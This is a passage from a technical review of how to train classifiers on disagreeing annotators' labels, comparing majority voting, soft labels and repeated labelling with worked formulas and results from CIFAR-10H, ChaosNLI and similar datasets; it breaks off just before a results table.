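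Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. It would treat the minority's labels as errors, and so give less weight to these annotators' "offensive" labels on every other comment too. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model meant to avoid this by estimating a separate true answer for each group of annotators, so that annotators count as unreliable only when they depart from their own group's answer.

Projects also use reliability scores to decide whom to keep. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scores annotators by how well they agree with each other and with themselves. In one project, weighting by these scores raised a classifier's F1 from 0.691 to 0.740. In another, replacing a low-scoring annotator raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.396 to 0.465. Replacing whoever disagrees most will usually raise agreement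 whether or not that person was wrong, so the higher alpha is not evidence that the labels improved.

On some tasks, many annotators agree little with the majority label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority's on eight tasks. When the task was to recognize disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. On sentiment, agreement was also very low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. Some of these people may have been careless, but average agreement on sentiment also varied by race, at 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. That difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and the researchers found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation.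 *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of work on annotation, makes the much broader claim that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, which the sentiment data support only weakly.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers better evidence that dissenters often read the item properly. It examines HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that led them to each label. On posts that divided annotators between "hate" and "offensive", most pairs who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words, and some exactly the same ones. They had evidently noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it counted as hate. One of them may still have misunderstood the definition of hate speech. The three models tested matched the majority label on about 70 per cent of the disputed posts.

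### All the labels or only the majority

A team doesn't have to aggregate before training. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare a classifier trained on every annotation with one trained on majority labels. They assume two classes, and annotators who label each item independently with probabilities that depend on its features x:

P(offensive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

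Here θ is a list of weights that all annotators share, and θ·x is the item's score. A score of zero means that annotators split evenly, and a high score means that nearly all of them choose "offensive". The direction of θ determines which side of the boundary each item falls on, and therefore the classifier's accuracy, while the length of θ determines how confident the predictions are.

If the classifier has this same form, both kinds of training find the right direction given enough items, but training on majority labels takes more items. With m annotators per item and normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/m with all the labels but only 1/√m with majority labels. Going from one annotator to 25 divides the variance by 25 with all the labels and by roughly 5 with majority labels. Majority labels benefit less from extra annotators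 because a classifier learns where the boundary is from items whose labels are uncertain, and with many annotators the majority label is nearly certain on all but the most evenly divided items.

Majority labels also make the classifier overconfident, and adding annotators makes this worse, because the length of the estimated θ grows in proportion to √m. Suppose 60 per cent of people would call a comment offensive. The majority vote of five annotators will call it offensive 68 per cent of the time. With 25 annotators, it will do so 85 per cent of the time. A model trained on majority labels learns these inflated figures. If the number of annotators and the curve linking scores to votes are unknown, the majority labels alone aren't enough to correct the figures, because different values of θ can produce identical labels, as Cheng and colleagues prove.

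All this assumes that the classifier uses the right curve. If it uses the wrong one, perhaps because some annotators are more reliable than others, the variance with all the labels stops shrinking as m grows. With majority labels it keeps shrinking at the slower rate, because a majority label depends only on which label got more votes, so the exact curve matters less. The classifier trained on majority labels is still overconfident, but it finds the boundary more robustly. Cheng and colleagues also show how to recover the faster rate by estimating each annotator's reliability, as crowdsourcing methods do, and using it to model every annotation during training instead of choosing a single label for each item.

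Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, start from an assumption closer to Dawid and Skene's. Each item has a true label, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with a probability that depends only on the true class. Aggregating gives a team fewer wrong labels, while keeping the labels separate gives it more labels to learn from. Wei and colleagues derive an upper limit on the classifier's extra error under each approach. With ordinary training, the limit is lower for separate labels when

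α / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

where α is the amount by which aggregation lowers the share of wrong labels, η measures how much extra information the separate labels carry, N is the number of items, and the limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

For five annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time, α is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so the left side is at least 0.14. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the right side is only 0.04, so the condition is not met, which favours aggregation. If the annotators are right only 55 per cent of the time, voting hardly helps (α = 0.04) and the condition is easier to meet. Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are preferable when annotators are few or their error rate is high. However, the right side shrinks as the dataset grows and α does not, so large datasets will rarely meet the condition. The condition also compares worst-case limits,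 and the method with the lower limit need not have the lower error.

### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 crowd labels, and on the CIFAR-10H images. They trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained image network. For the birds, using all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than using majority labels, meaning that predicted probabilities were closer to the annotators' split. On the full CIFAR-10H set it made little difference, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80 per cent of the images. On 441 images where at most 90 per cent of annotators agreed, using all the labels was again better.

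They also used a neural network to generate labels of adjustable accuracy for CIFAR-10. Using all the labels worked better than using majority labels, Dawid and Skene's method, or GLAD, a related method that also estimates how difficult each item is. This test favours using all the labels, since the classifiers had the same form as the process that generated the labels.

Wei and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10H. With 49 annotations per image, training on majority labels gave 81.7 per cent accuracy and training on separate labels gave 80.8 per cent. The gap widened to about two points with training losses designed for noisy labels. The results may conflict because the two teams scored their models differently. Cheng and colleagues used contested images and counted a prediction as wrong for each annotator who disagreed with it. Wei and colleagues included the easy images and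 measured accuracy, which gives a model no credit for matching the annotators' uncertainty.

Wei and colleagues' evidence for separate labels comes mainly from simulations. On CIFAR-10 with artificial errors, separate labels tended to do better when annotators were few or often wrong, and aggregation did better when they were many or mostly right. Aggregation also tended to do better on two small datasets with only two classes. The test on human annotations used CIFAR-10N, which has three per image, about 18 per cent of them wrong. Separate labels reached 89.8 per cent accuracy there and majority labels 89.5 per cent. A significance test covering all three training losses gave a p-value of 0.71, so the experiment found no reliable difference. Wei and colleagues misread this test and take the result as favouring separate labels.

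### Without a true label

If people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is offensive, it makes no sense to say that an annotator is right about it 70 per cent of the time. But the binomial sum still applies if 70 per cent is the share of the population that would call the comment offensive. The majority of five annotators drawn at random from that population will then match the population's majority 84 per cent of the time. Voting therefore usually finds the most common opinion, which may be enough for a user who needs a single answer.

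Dawid and Skene's method loses more. Its error rates now measure how often each annotator disagrees with the consensus, and annotators who share a minority view will disagree with it on the same items, so their "errors" are no longer independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out a further assumption, that an annotator's response depends on the item only through its true label. A blatant insult and a sarcastic remark would then divide annotators equally if both were truly offensive, which is hard to reconcile with findings on the causes of disagreement.

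Wei and colleagues' condition depends on the share of wrong labels, so it can't be applied to items without a right answer. Counting every minority label as wrong would assume that the minority has no valid reason to disagree.

The calibration result of Cheng and colleagues holds even when the less common label isn't a mistake, because it requires only that people label an item one way with some probability. A model trained on majority labels will still overstate how many people would call a comment offensive. Whether this is a fault depends on how the model is scored. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that under the standard calibration measure, which uses majority labels, a model counts as underconfident if it gives 62 per cent to a label that 62 per cent of people chose.

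Their claim that training on all the labels finds the boundary faster is less secure, because their model assumes that annotators can differ in reliability but all lean the same way on any given item. That assumption fails for the tweets about immigration and Brexit, which split the Muslim immigrants and the other annotators. A flexible enough classifier trained on all of their labels could still learn the overall split.

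Nobody can reconstruct individual annotations from majority labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge dataset creators to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether to aggregate them.

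## Training on soft labels

A team that keeps each annotator's labels can train a model on the distribution of votes for each item, called a soft label, instead of the majority label. The usual method is to use the soft label as the target in the cross-entropy loss. The model's architecture can stay the same because a classifier already outputs a probability for each class.

### The loss and its gradient

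A neural network first gives each class a score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

q(c) = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Since the probabilities in the soft label p add up to one, substituting this into the cross-entropy gives

H(p, q) = −Σ_c p(c) z_c + ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

When z_c increases, the first term changes at the rate −p(c) and the second at the rate q(c). The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the target:

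∂H/∂z_c = q(c) − p(c)

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.8 for the comment that three of five annotators found offensive. With the majority label, the gradient for "offensive" is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so training raises the prediction. With the soft label it is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so training lowers it. If the logits moved by exactly these amounts, the prediction would go to 0.86 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. (In a real network the change passes through weights that all items share, so the other comments' targets matter too.)

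The gradient reaches zero at a prediction of 0.6 with the soft label, but only at a probability of 1 with the majority label. No finite logits can produce a probability of 1, so training on this comment's majority label keeps raising the model's confidence.

If one of the five votes is drawn at random and used as the training label, the gradient is −0.2 with probability 0.6 and +0.8 with probability 0.4, which averages +0.2. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) therefore treats training on freshly drawn labels as having the same objective, on average, as training on soft labels. The same is true of including the comment in the training data once per annotation.

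Cross-entropy can also be split into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ_c p(c) ln (p(c) / q(c))

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. For the comment, the loss of 0.778 is the sum of the entropy, 0.673, and the divergence, 0.105.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older way of softening a target that needs no annotator votes. It takes a fixed share ε from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the labelled class gets 1 − ε + ε/K. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the majority label becomes (0.95, 0.05). The gradient for a prediction of 0.8 is −0.15, so training still raises the prediction.

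A comment that all five annotators found offensive gets the same target of (0.95, 0.05). Setting ε to 0.8 would produce the right target for the contested comment, but it would also train the model to predict 40 per cent disagreement on every unanimous one. Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues point out in *Beyond Black & White* (2021) that soft labels lower a model's confidence only on unclear cases.

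### Classes that nobody chose

A soft label gives zero probability to any class that no annotator chose, and with few annotators and many classes, that class may be the right one. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) found in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* that no annotator had chosen the gold label for 11 per cent of the items in two sparsely annotated datasets. One has about five part-of-speech annotations for each word in a set of tweets. The other, LabelMe, has about 2.5 annotations per outdoor photograph.

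They therefore also tried applying the softmax function to the vote counts, which gives every class some probability. A vote of three to two becomes (0.73, 0.27) instead of (0.6, 0.4). But softmax depends on the difference between the counts, so a vote of 30 to 20 becomes (0.99995, 0.00005), which is practically a majority label. In line with this, softmax gave higher accuracy than plain vote shares on the word tags (80.0 against 79.0 per cent) and on LabelMe (84.9 against 83.5), but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10H (65.5 against 66.6), which has about 51 votes per image.

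### Other losses

Other losses besides cross-entropy accept soft targets. In *Scaling and Disagreements*, Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) compared cross-entropy with squared error, KL divergence and reverse KL divergence, D(q‖p), on five datasets. On CIFAR-10H, squared error and reverse KL were about three points less accurate than cross-entropy and KL. On the other datasets the differences were small. Reverse KL's lead on LabelMe was only 0.19 points and not significant, despite an earlier hypothesis that it suits data with overlapping classes, such as LabelMe.

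Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the target, so they have the same gradient and should train the same model. Yet in this comparison, the models trained with them on a dataset of Arabic tweets labelled for misogyny had accuracies of 77.8 and 76.4 per cent, a difference of two of the 145 test tweets. Differences of that size between the other losses could just as easily come from chance or a detail of the software.

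Reverse KL, like ordinary KL, reaches its minimum of zero when the prediction equals the target. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reject it because they believe that its minimum is a hard label. For the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), they put the minimum at (1, 0, 0), but the divergence there is 0.51. Reverse and ordinary KL differ when a model can't match its targets, in which case reverse KL favours predictions that concentrate probability on a few classes. Reverse KL is also infinite if the model gives any probability to a class without votes, so in practice it needs softmax labels or a small added constant. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) tries as a loss on HateXplain, stays finite in that case.

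Uma, Almanea and Poesio also let a model learn a scaling factor for each item's logits, so that it could flatten its prediction on difficult items and learn less from them. This raised accuracy on LabelMe from 85.0 to 86.3 per cent, perhaps because several labels often fit the same photograph and annotators have to choose between them more or less at random. On CIFAR-10H, it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

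### The soft label as a second task

A team that needs a single answer can keep the hard label as its main target and add soft-label prediction as an auxiliary task. Fornaciari and colleagues built networks with two outputs on top of shared layers. One output predicts the hard label, the other predicts the soft label, and the training loss is the sum of their losses. The final answer comes from the first output, so the soft label affects it only through the shared layers.

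They tested this on tagging words in tweets and on deciding whether a stem belongs to a word. Both datasets have gold labels that differ from the crowd's majority, so adding the crowd's soft labels gives a network extra information, which alone might improve it. To rule this out, they also trained with majority labels as the main target, so that both outputs learned from the same votes. With reverse KL as the auxiliary loss, accuracy against the gold labels still rose from 77.8 to 79.2 per cent on a separate set of tweets and from 71.3 to 77.5 per cent on stems. However, the F1 score on stems fell from 58.9 to 57.9, so the network may simply have become more inclined to give the more common answer.

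The survey by Uma and colleagues similarly found that training on soft labels alone worked best for datasets with many careful judgments per item. For the other datasets, combining gold and soft labels generally gave the best results when evaluated against the gold labels.

### Asking annotators how sure they are

A vote doesn't record how sure the annotator was. If every annotator is 51 per cent sure a blurry picture shows a truck and 49 per cent sure it shows a car, they will all vote "truck" and the soft label will be (1, 0). Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked for probabilities instead. Each annotator gave the most likely class and its probability, optionally a second class and its probability, and any classes the picture definitely didn't show. If someone gave 70 per cent to "truck" and 20 per cent to "automobile",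 the researchers spread the other 10 per cent over the classes that person hadn't ruled out. They then averaged the annotators' distributions.

Averaging annotators' stated confidence can overturn a majority. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment offensive and are 90, 60 and 60 per cent sure, while the other two are each 90 per cent sure that it isn't. The average probability of "offensive" is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.46, so "not offensive" becomes the more probable label. This average reflects the annotators' beliefs, and it may differ from the share of people who would choose each label. Collins and colleagues reduced this difference by asking annotators to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond.

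They collected about six of these distributions for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them difficult, and trained models with soft labels on 900 images and hard labels on the rest. Cross-entropy against the CIFAR-10H votes on 3,000 other images was 2.03 when all the training labels were hard, 1.33 when the 900 soft labels came from about 51 votes each, and 1.37 when they came from six stated distributions. Six people stating distributions can therefore do nearly as well as 51 people voting, but they take longer in total. A stated distribution took a median of 32 seconds and a vote about 1.8, so each image needed 192 seconds for the distributions and 92 for the votes.

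The percentages that annotators stated may add little. In another test, the researchers ignored them and gave equal probability to the one or two classes each annotator had named. Cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 when they used everything the annotators provided, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Stated probabilities are more clearly useful when there are few annotators. With one annotator per image, the loss on test images altered to mislead the model was 12.6 with a stated distribution and 19.2 with a vote.

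Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, applied the idea to text, using 3,221 tweets labelled for their stance on COVID-19 vaccines and 1,480 articles debunking disinformation, sorted by topic. Most of the improvement on the tweets came from weighting votes by confidence, which doesn't require soft labels:

| Target, vaccine tweets | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
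| Majority label | 70.2 | 0.237 |
| Hard label, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 |
| The same with label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | 68.8 | 0.167 |
| Soft label from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 |
| Soft label from confidence and second choices | 74.5 | 0.106 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over classes, and calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Once the votes were weighted, switching from hard to soft labels added only 0.6 points of F1 but nearly halved the calibration error. On the debunking articles, label smoothing was as well calibrated as the soft labels, though its F1 was 2.3 points lower. Wu and colleagues tested only on items whose annotators were confident and, where there were several, agreed, so these results measure how well a model finds a true label but not how well it predicts disagreement. They also tried several scales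 for converting confidence ratings into probabilities and chose the one that worked best, which may overstate the benefit of the confidence-based labels.

People differ in what they mean by "90 per cent". Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting each annotator's confidence according to how often others agreed with them. The adjustment raised F1 on the tweets to 75.2 but lowered it on the articles from 71.1 to 70.4, probably because fewer annotators had labelled the same items there. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) objects that accurate probabilities are hard to give and that a project may still need several annotators. It proposes adding a single piece of information about the other classes to each hard label.

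### The early result on CIFAR-10H

The case for soft labels in deep learning draws heavily on work by Peterson and colleagues, who trained eight image networks on 9,000 images from CIFAR-10H, once with the original hard labels and once with soft labels from people. They then tested each network against the ground-truth labels of other datasets, some quite unlike the training images.

On 50,000 similar images, soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent and cut cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. The gains were larger on a collection where, for example, zebras counted as horses and ibexes as deer. Accuracy there rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent, and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

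In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues checked whether any softening would have done as well. They took networks already trained on 50,000 hard-labelled images and trained them further with different targets. One was a soft label for each class, so that every picture of a cat had the average label of all cat pictures. These are the cross-entropies averaged over the eight networks:

| Further training on | Against human votes | Against ground truth on 2,000 new images |
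|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth labels | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| One soft label per class | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| One soft label per image | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Training on the distribution of human labels for each image helps a network predict how people would divide over a particular image. Information about which classes people sometimes confuse, such as cats and dogs, was nearly enough to increase the probability the network assigned to the true class of new images.

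Soft labels also made the networks somewhat harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. Under one such attack, they about halved cross-entropy and raised accuracy for five of the eight networks. A stronger attack still reduced accuracy to 1 per cent or less.

### Contested text and images

CIFAR-10H annotators agree on most images, so Singh and colleagues used a contested subset of it. They also used two text datasets, ChaosNLI (two parts of it) and POPQUORN, in which people rate how polite a text is. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on features from a large pretrained model, which they left unchanged. They tuned the settings separately for majority and soft labels and repeated the training ten times. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for majority labels and the second for soft labels.

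| Dataset | Annotations per item | Accuracy (%) | KL divergence from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8 → 55.3 | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0 → 52.0 | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, contested subset | 50 | 78.5 → 78.1 | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' split on all three datasets, but accuracy changed significantly only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32 per cent, but their own figures are 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20.

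They also checked whether models were less certain on the items that divided people, by correlating the entropy of the predictions with the entropy of the votes. Soft labels raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images and from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI. The researchers stress that the ChaosNLI correlation more than doubled, but 0.28 is still low, so even with 100 votes per training item, the classifier could only roughly predict which sentence pairs people would disagree about.

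### Softness or corrected labels

When a team replaces original labels with soft labels from new annotators, it may also correct mistakes. One CIFAR-10 image has the original label "deer", but of the 50 people who labelled it for CIFAR-10H, 33 chose "dog", 13 "deer" and 4 "horse". A network trained on the soft label learns that the image is ambiguous and that its most likely class is "dog". Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with the original labels, so their gains could come from the information about uncertainty or from the corrected classes.

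Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two. They had 480 people re-annotate parts of MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, and of Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images a neural network generated by blending two digits. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, so they didn't have to give percentages. Each image got about six annotations. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3 per cent of the MNIST images and 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

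The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Moving from the original to the new majority label corrects the label without softening it. Moving from there to the soft label softens it without changing the top class. The table has the change in accuracy at each step, as a range over the three networks, measured against the new majority labels:

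| Test images | Correcting the label | Softening the label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous, annotators divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Soft labels therefore added 4.0 to 7.1 points on the ambiguous set, beyond the gain from the corrections. They helped even on test images that all annotators agreed on, presumably because the networks no longer had to fit a single digit to every unclear training image. On MNIST the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and were statistically significant only on images that annotators disagreed on and for the two more capable networks.

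The results depend heavily on the choice of test labels. On the ambiguous images that divided annotators, networks trained on the original labels scored 77 to 88 per cent when tested against the original labels, while networks trained on human labels scored only 48 to 59 per cent. The networks trained on human labels did better when tested against the new labels. Training on soft labels helped with both sets of test labels. Even when tested against the original labels of the ambiguous images, networks trained on soft labels scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher than those trained on the new majority labels.

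The effect on the predicted distributions was larger. On ambiguous images that divided annotators, training on soft labels instead of majority labels lowered the KL divergence from the human soft labels from 0.91–0.92 to 0.48–0.55. The divergence hardly changed on MNIST images that annotators labeled unanimously. Pavlovic and colleagues caution against applying these results to natural photographs or language, since they used small networks and digits to exclude other influences.

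### Soft labels from three people

The main objection to soft labels is that most datasets have too few annotators to estimate them. If 60 per cent of people would call a comment offensive, the share of three annotators who do so has a standard deviation of 0.28, and all three will agree 28 per cent of the time. With 50 annotators, the standard deviation is 0.07. Singh and colleagues argue that the annotators' distribution is the correct target and "not a noisy estimate of it". This is nearly true when each item has 100 annotations, but not when items average 6.7, as in POPQUORN.

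Sampling noise harms training less than these figures suggest. Over many similar comments, soft labels from three annotators still average 0.6, so the gradients average out to the right value. Majority labels from three annotators would average 0.65. A model can therefore learn well from poor soft labels if it picks up patterns common to many comments, but it will learn the noise if it memorizes each comment. Softmax labels lose some of this advantage, since with five annotators they would average 0.64.

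Annotators' mistakes are a more serious problem, because a common misreading doesn't average out of the soft labels. In the 2020 experiments by Uma and colleagues, the average annotator matched the gold label less than 70 per cent of the time on the word tags and on LabelMe. Soft labels gave 80.0 and 84.9 per cent accuracy on these datasets, compared with 89.2 and 97.2 for gold labels. On CIFAR-10H, where annotators were 95 per cent accurate, soft labels did slightly better than gold ones (66.6 against 65.2). When experts can settle the right answer and the crowd is unreliable, the experts' labels are the better target for accuracy. A descriptive dataset has no such answer, so the remedy is to check the annotators.

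If the only alternative is the majority label, though, soft labels have helped even with very few annotators. With about 2.5 annotations per photograph in LabelMe, they raised accuracy from 80.4 to 84.9 per cent and cut cross-entropy against the crowd's labels from 3.07 to 1.64. Plain vote shares, without softmax, reached 83.5 per cent accuracy. The POPQUORN result is for fewer than seven annotations per item, and Pavlovic and colleagues conclude from theirs that about six are enough to improve calibration substantially. Neither team trained on larger panels for the same items, so they can't tell how much more a seventh or a fiftieth annotator would have added. (The small panels also make the test labels noisy.)

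Answering that requires a dataset with many annotations per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* uses items with 100 annotations each and builds soft labels from random subsets of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100. It trains 25 models at each size and measures how much of the full improvement over majority labels remains. As its title indicates, the number of annotators at which the gains level off depends on the metric. This is plausible because a few votes often identify the most popular class but give only a rough idea of how many people prefer the others.

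A project also doesn't need the same number of annotators for every item. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of their images accounted for most of the disagreement, so a team could collect a few votes on everything and spend the rest of its budget on the items people disagree about. Their full collection of half a million judgments cost only about $3,900, with 2,571 people paid $1.50 each.

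## Training on disaggregated annotations

A team can also train on the annotations themselves. In repeated labelling, the comment that three of five annotators found offensive appears in the training data five times, once with each annotator's label. With cross-entropy loss, the best prediction is 0.6, the same as for the soft label. The two methods can still produce different models because their training updates differ.

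### A workaround for old software

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis described an early version of the method, which they called "multiplied examples", in *Get Another Label?* (2008). Their term "repeated labeling" referred only to collecting several labels per item. They wanted to keep the uncertainty that a majority vote discards, but the software of the time didn't accept soft labels, so they copied each item once for every distinct label it had received and gave each copy a weight. The comment would become two entries, "offensive" with weight 0.6 and "not offensive" with weight 0.4.

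The printed formula instead divides one by the number of times a label occurs, so the weights would be 1/3 for "offensive" and 1/2 for "not offensive", and the minority label would outweigh the majority label. The weights were meant to preserve the split, so this is presumably an error.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with two classes, including one on mushrooms and one on spam. They simulated five labels per item from annotators who were right with a fixed probability, trained decision trees on these labels and measured accuracy against the true labels. When annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, the weighted copies did at least as well as majority labels on every dataset and better on most. At 80 per cent, the advantage disappeared.

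This is probably because majority labels treat narrow and unanimous votes alike, while weighted copies let unanimous votes count for more. When five annotators are each right 60 per cent of the time, 58 per cent of votes are three to two. If the classes are equally common, the winner of such a vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a unanimous vote. When each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time, so there is little left to gain from weighting.

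These simulated annotators made mistakes equally often on every item, so no item was more contested than any other. The experiment therefore shows that separate labels can help a model learn despite annotators' mistakes, but not whether they help it learn which items people disagree about.

### The link to soft labels

Suppose an item has J annotations y_1, …, y_J, and n_c of them name class c. The model's prediction q depends only on the item, so it is the same for every copy. Adding up the cross-entropy losses of the copies gives

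Σ_j −ln q(y_j) = −Σ_c n_c ln q(c) = J · (−Σ_c p(c) ln q(c)) = J · H(p, q)

where p(c) = n_c / J is the soft label. The loss from repeated labelling is therefore J times the soft-label loss. If every item has the same number of annotations, the total over the dataset is also J times as large, and multiplying a function by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

If a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.8 in the running example, each "offensive" copy has a loss of 0.223 and each "not offensive" copy has a loss of 1.609. The five losses add up to 3.89, which is five times the soft-label loss of 0.778. The gradients of the five copies average to +0.2, which equals the soft-label gradient.

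Wei and colleagues compared training on separate labels with training on aggregated labels. They define the loss for separate labels as the average loss over an item's annotations. With cross-entropy, this equals the soft-label loss, so their cross-entropy results are also evidence about soft labels, although they presented the question as whether to aggregate.

The link also holds for squared error, where averaging over the copies adds only a constant that the model can't change. It fails for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of q, the distance is 2(1 − q) from an "offensive" copy and 2q from a "not offensive" one, and the average over the five copies is 1.2 − 0.4q. This average is lowest at q = 1, so training on separate copies would push the model towards the majority label, whereas the distance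 from the soft label is lowest at q = 0.6.

### Item weights, noise and longer epochs

Even with cross-entropy, the methods differ when some items have more annotations than others. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) uses a dataset of abusive dialogue with two to seven annotations per item. With repeated labelling, an item with seven annotations counts three and a half times as much as an item with two.

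Soft labels and repeated labelling can lead to different predictions when comments have different numbers of annotators. Suppose a model can't tell two comments apart and has to give both the same probability of being offensive. One comment has two annotators, who both called it offensive. The other has seven, two of whom called it offensive. Soft labels give the comments equal weight, so the best prediction is (1 + 2/7) / 2 = 0.64. Repeated labelling pools the nine annotations, so the best prediction is 4/9 = 0.44.

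Pooling is the better choice if chance decided how many people labelled each comment, because a share estimated from seven people is more reliable than one estimated from two. But some projects deliberately collect more labels where the answer is unclear, as Sheng and colleagues recommend. In their simulations with 60 per cent accurate annotators, average accuracy was 79.5 per cent when extra labels went to items where both the existing labels and a model were unsure, and 73.7 per cent when labels were spread evenly. Repeated labelling on data like these gives the hardest items the most influence. Weighting each copy by one divided by the item's number of annotations prevents this and restores the soft-label loss exactly. The issue is minor on CIFAR-10H, where every image has between 47 and 63 judgments, and doesn't arise on ChaosNLI, where every item has 100.

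Repeated labelling also makes each training step noisier. A network usually learns from small batches, so a step may include one copy of the comment and none of the others. *Same Target, Different Basins* gives the average squared length of the gradient when the label y comes from one randomly chosen annotation:

E‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + (1 − ‖p‖²)

Here e_y is the hard label written as a distribution, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. The term ‖q − p‖² is the squared length of the soft-label gradient, and the rest is noise. For the prediction (0.8, 0.2), that term is 0.08 and the noise is 0.48. When the prediction reaches (0.6, 0.4), the term is zero but the noise is still 0.48, so updates on single copies keep moving the prediction back and forth around (0.6, 0.4). Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this movement.

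The noise term is also the probability that two annotators drawn at random (with replacement) disagree, so it is zero for unanimous items and largest for evenly divided ones. The researchers confirmed this on CIFAR-10H, where the variance of the network's last-layer gradients correlated at 0.94 with the entropy of the votes.

Finally, an epoch, one pass through the training data, takes J times as long with repeated labelling. On ChaosNLI, in batches of 32, an epoch takes about 145 steps with soft labels and 14,500 with repeated labelling. (The weighted copies of Sheng and colleagues would need at most three entries per item, one for each class.) If a researcher trains both models for the same number of epochs, the model trained with repeated labelling gets 100 times as many updates, and a better result may be due to those extra updates rather than the labels.

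The extra entries are worth less than new items because they repeat the same texts. Wei and colleagues' theory includes a factor for how much the separate labels effectively enlarge the dataset. At 95 per cent confidence, the factor is about 1.6 for 50 annotations per item, while five annotations give no enlargement. The factor comes from a worst-case bound, so the true benefit may be larger.

Repeated labelling ignores who gave each label, so on the tweets where the Muslim immigrants disagreed with the other annotators, it can only teach a model to predict 0.5, as a soft label does.

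### One label per epoch

*Same Target, Different Basins* tests two ways of training on single annotations without lengthening the epoch:

- Stochastic label sampling (SLS) draws a new label for every item at the start of each epoch. The comment is "offensive" with probability 0.6 each time.
- Multipass shuffles an item's annotations once and then uses the next one in each epoch. After five epochs it has used all five of the comment's annotations, and it starts again.

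Both methods use each item once per epoch, so an item with many annotations counts no more than an item with few. On average, SLS has the same loss as training on soft labels, by the argument above.

Peterson and colleagues had already tried drawing labels from the human votes when they trained networks further on CIFAR-10H. For most networks, this gave nearly the same cross-entropy against human votes as soft labels did. On DenseNet, for example, it was 0.31 with drawn labels and 0.32 with soft labels. In the newer experiment, researchers made the same comparison by training ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from scratch for 200 epochs on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and testing it on the other 2,000. They also repeated the training with only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image, drawn from the full set. The table shows cross-entropy against the full set of votes, where lower is better.

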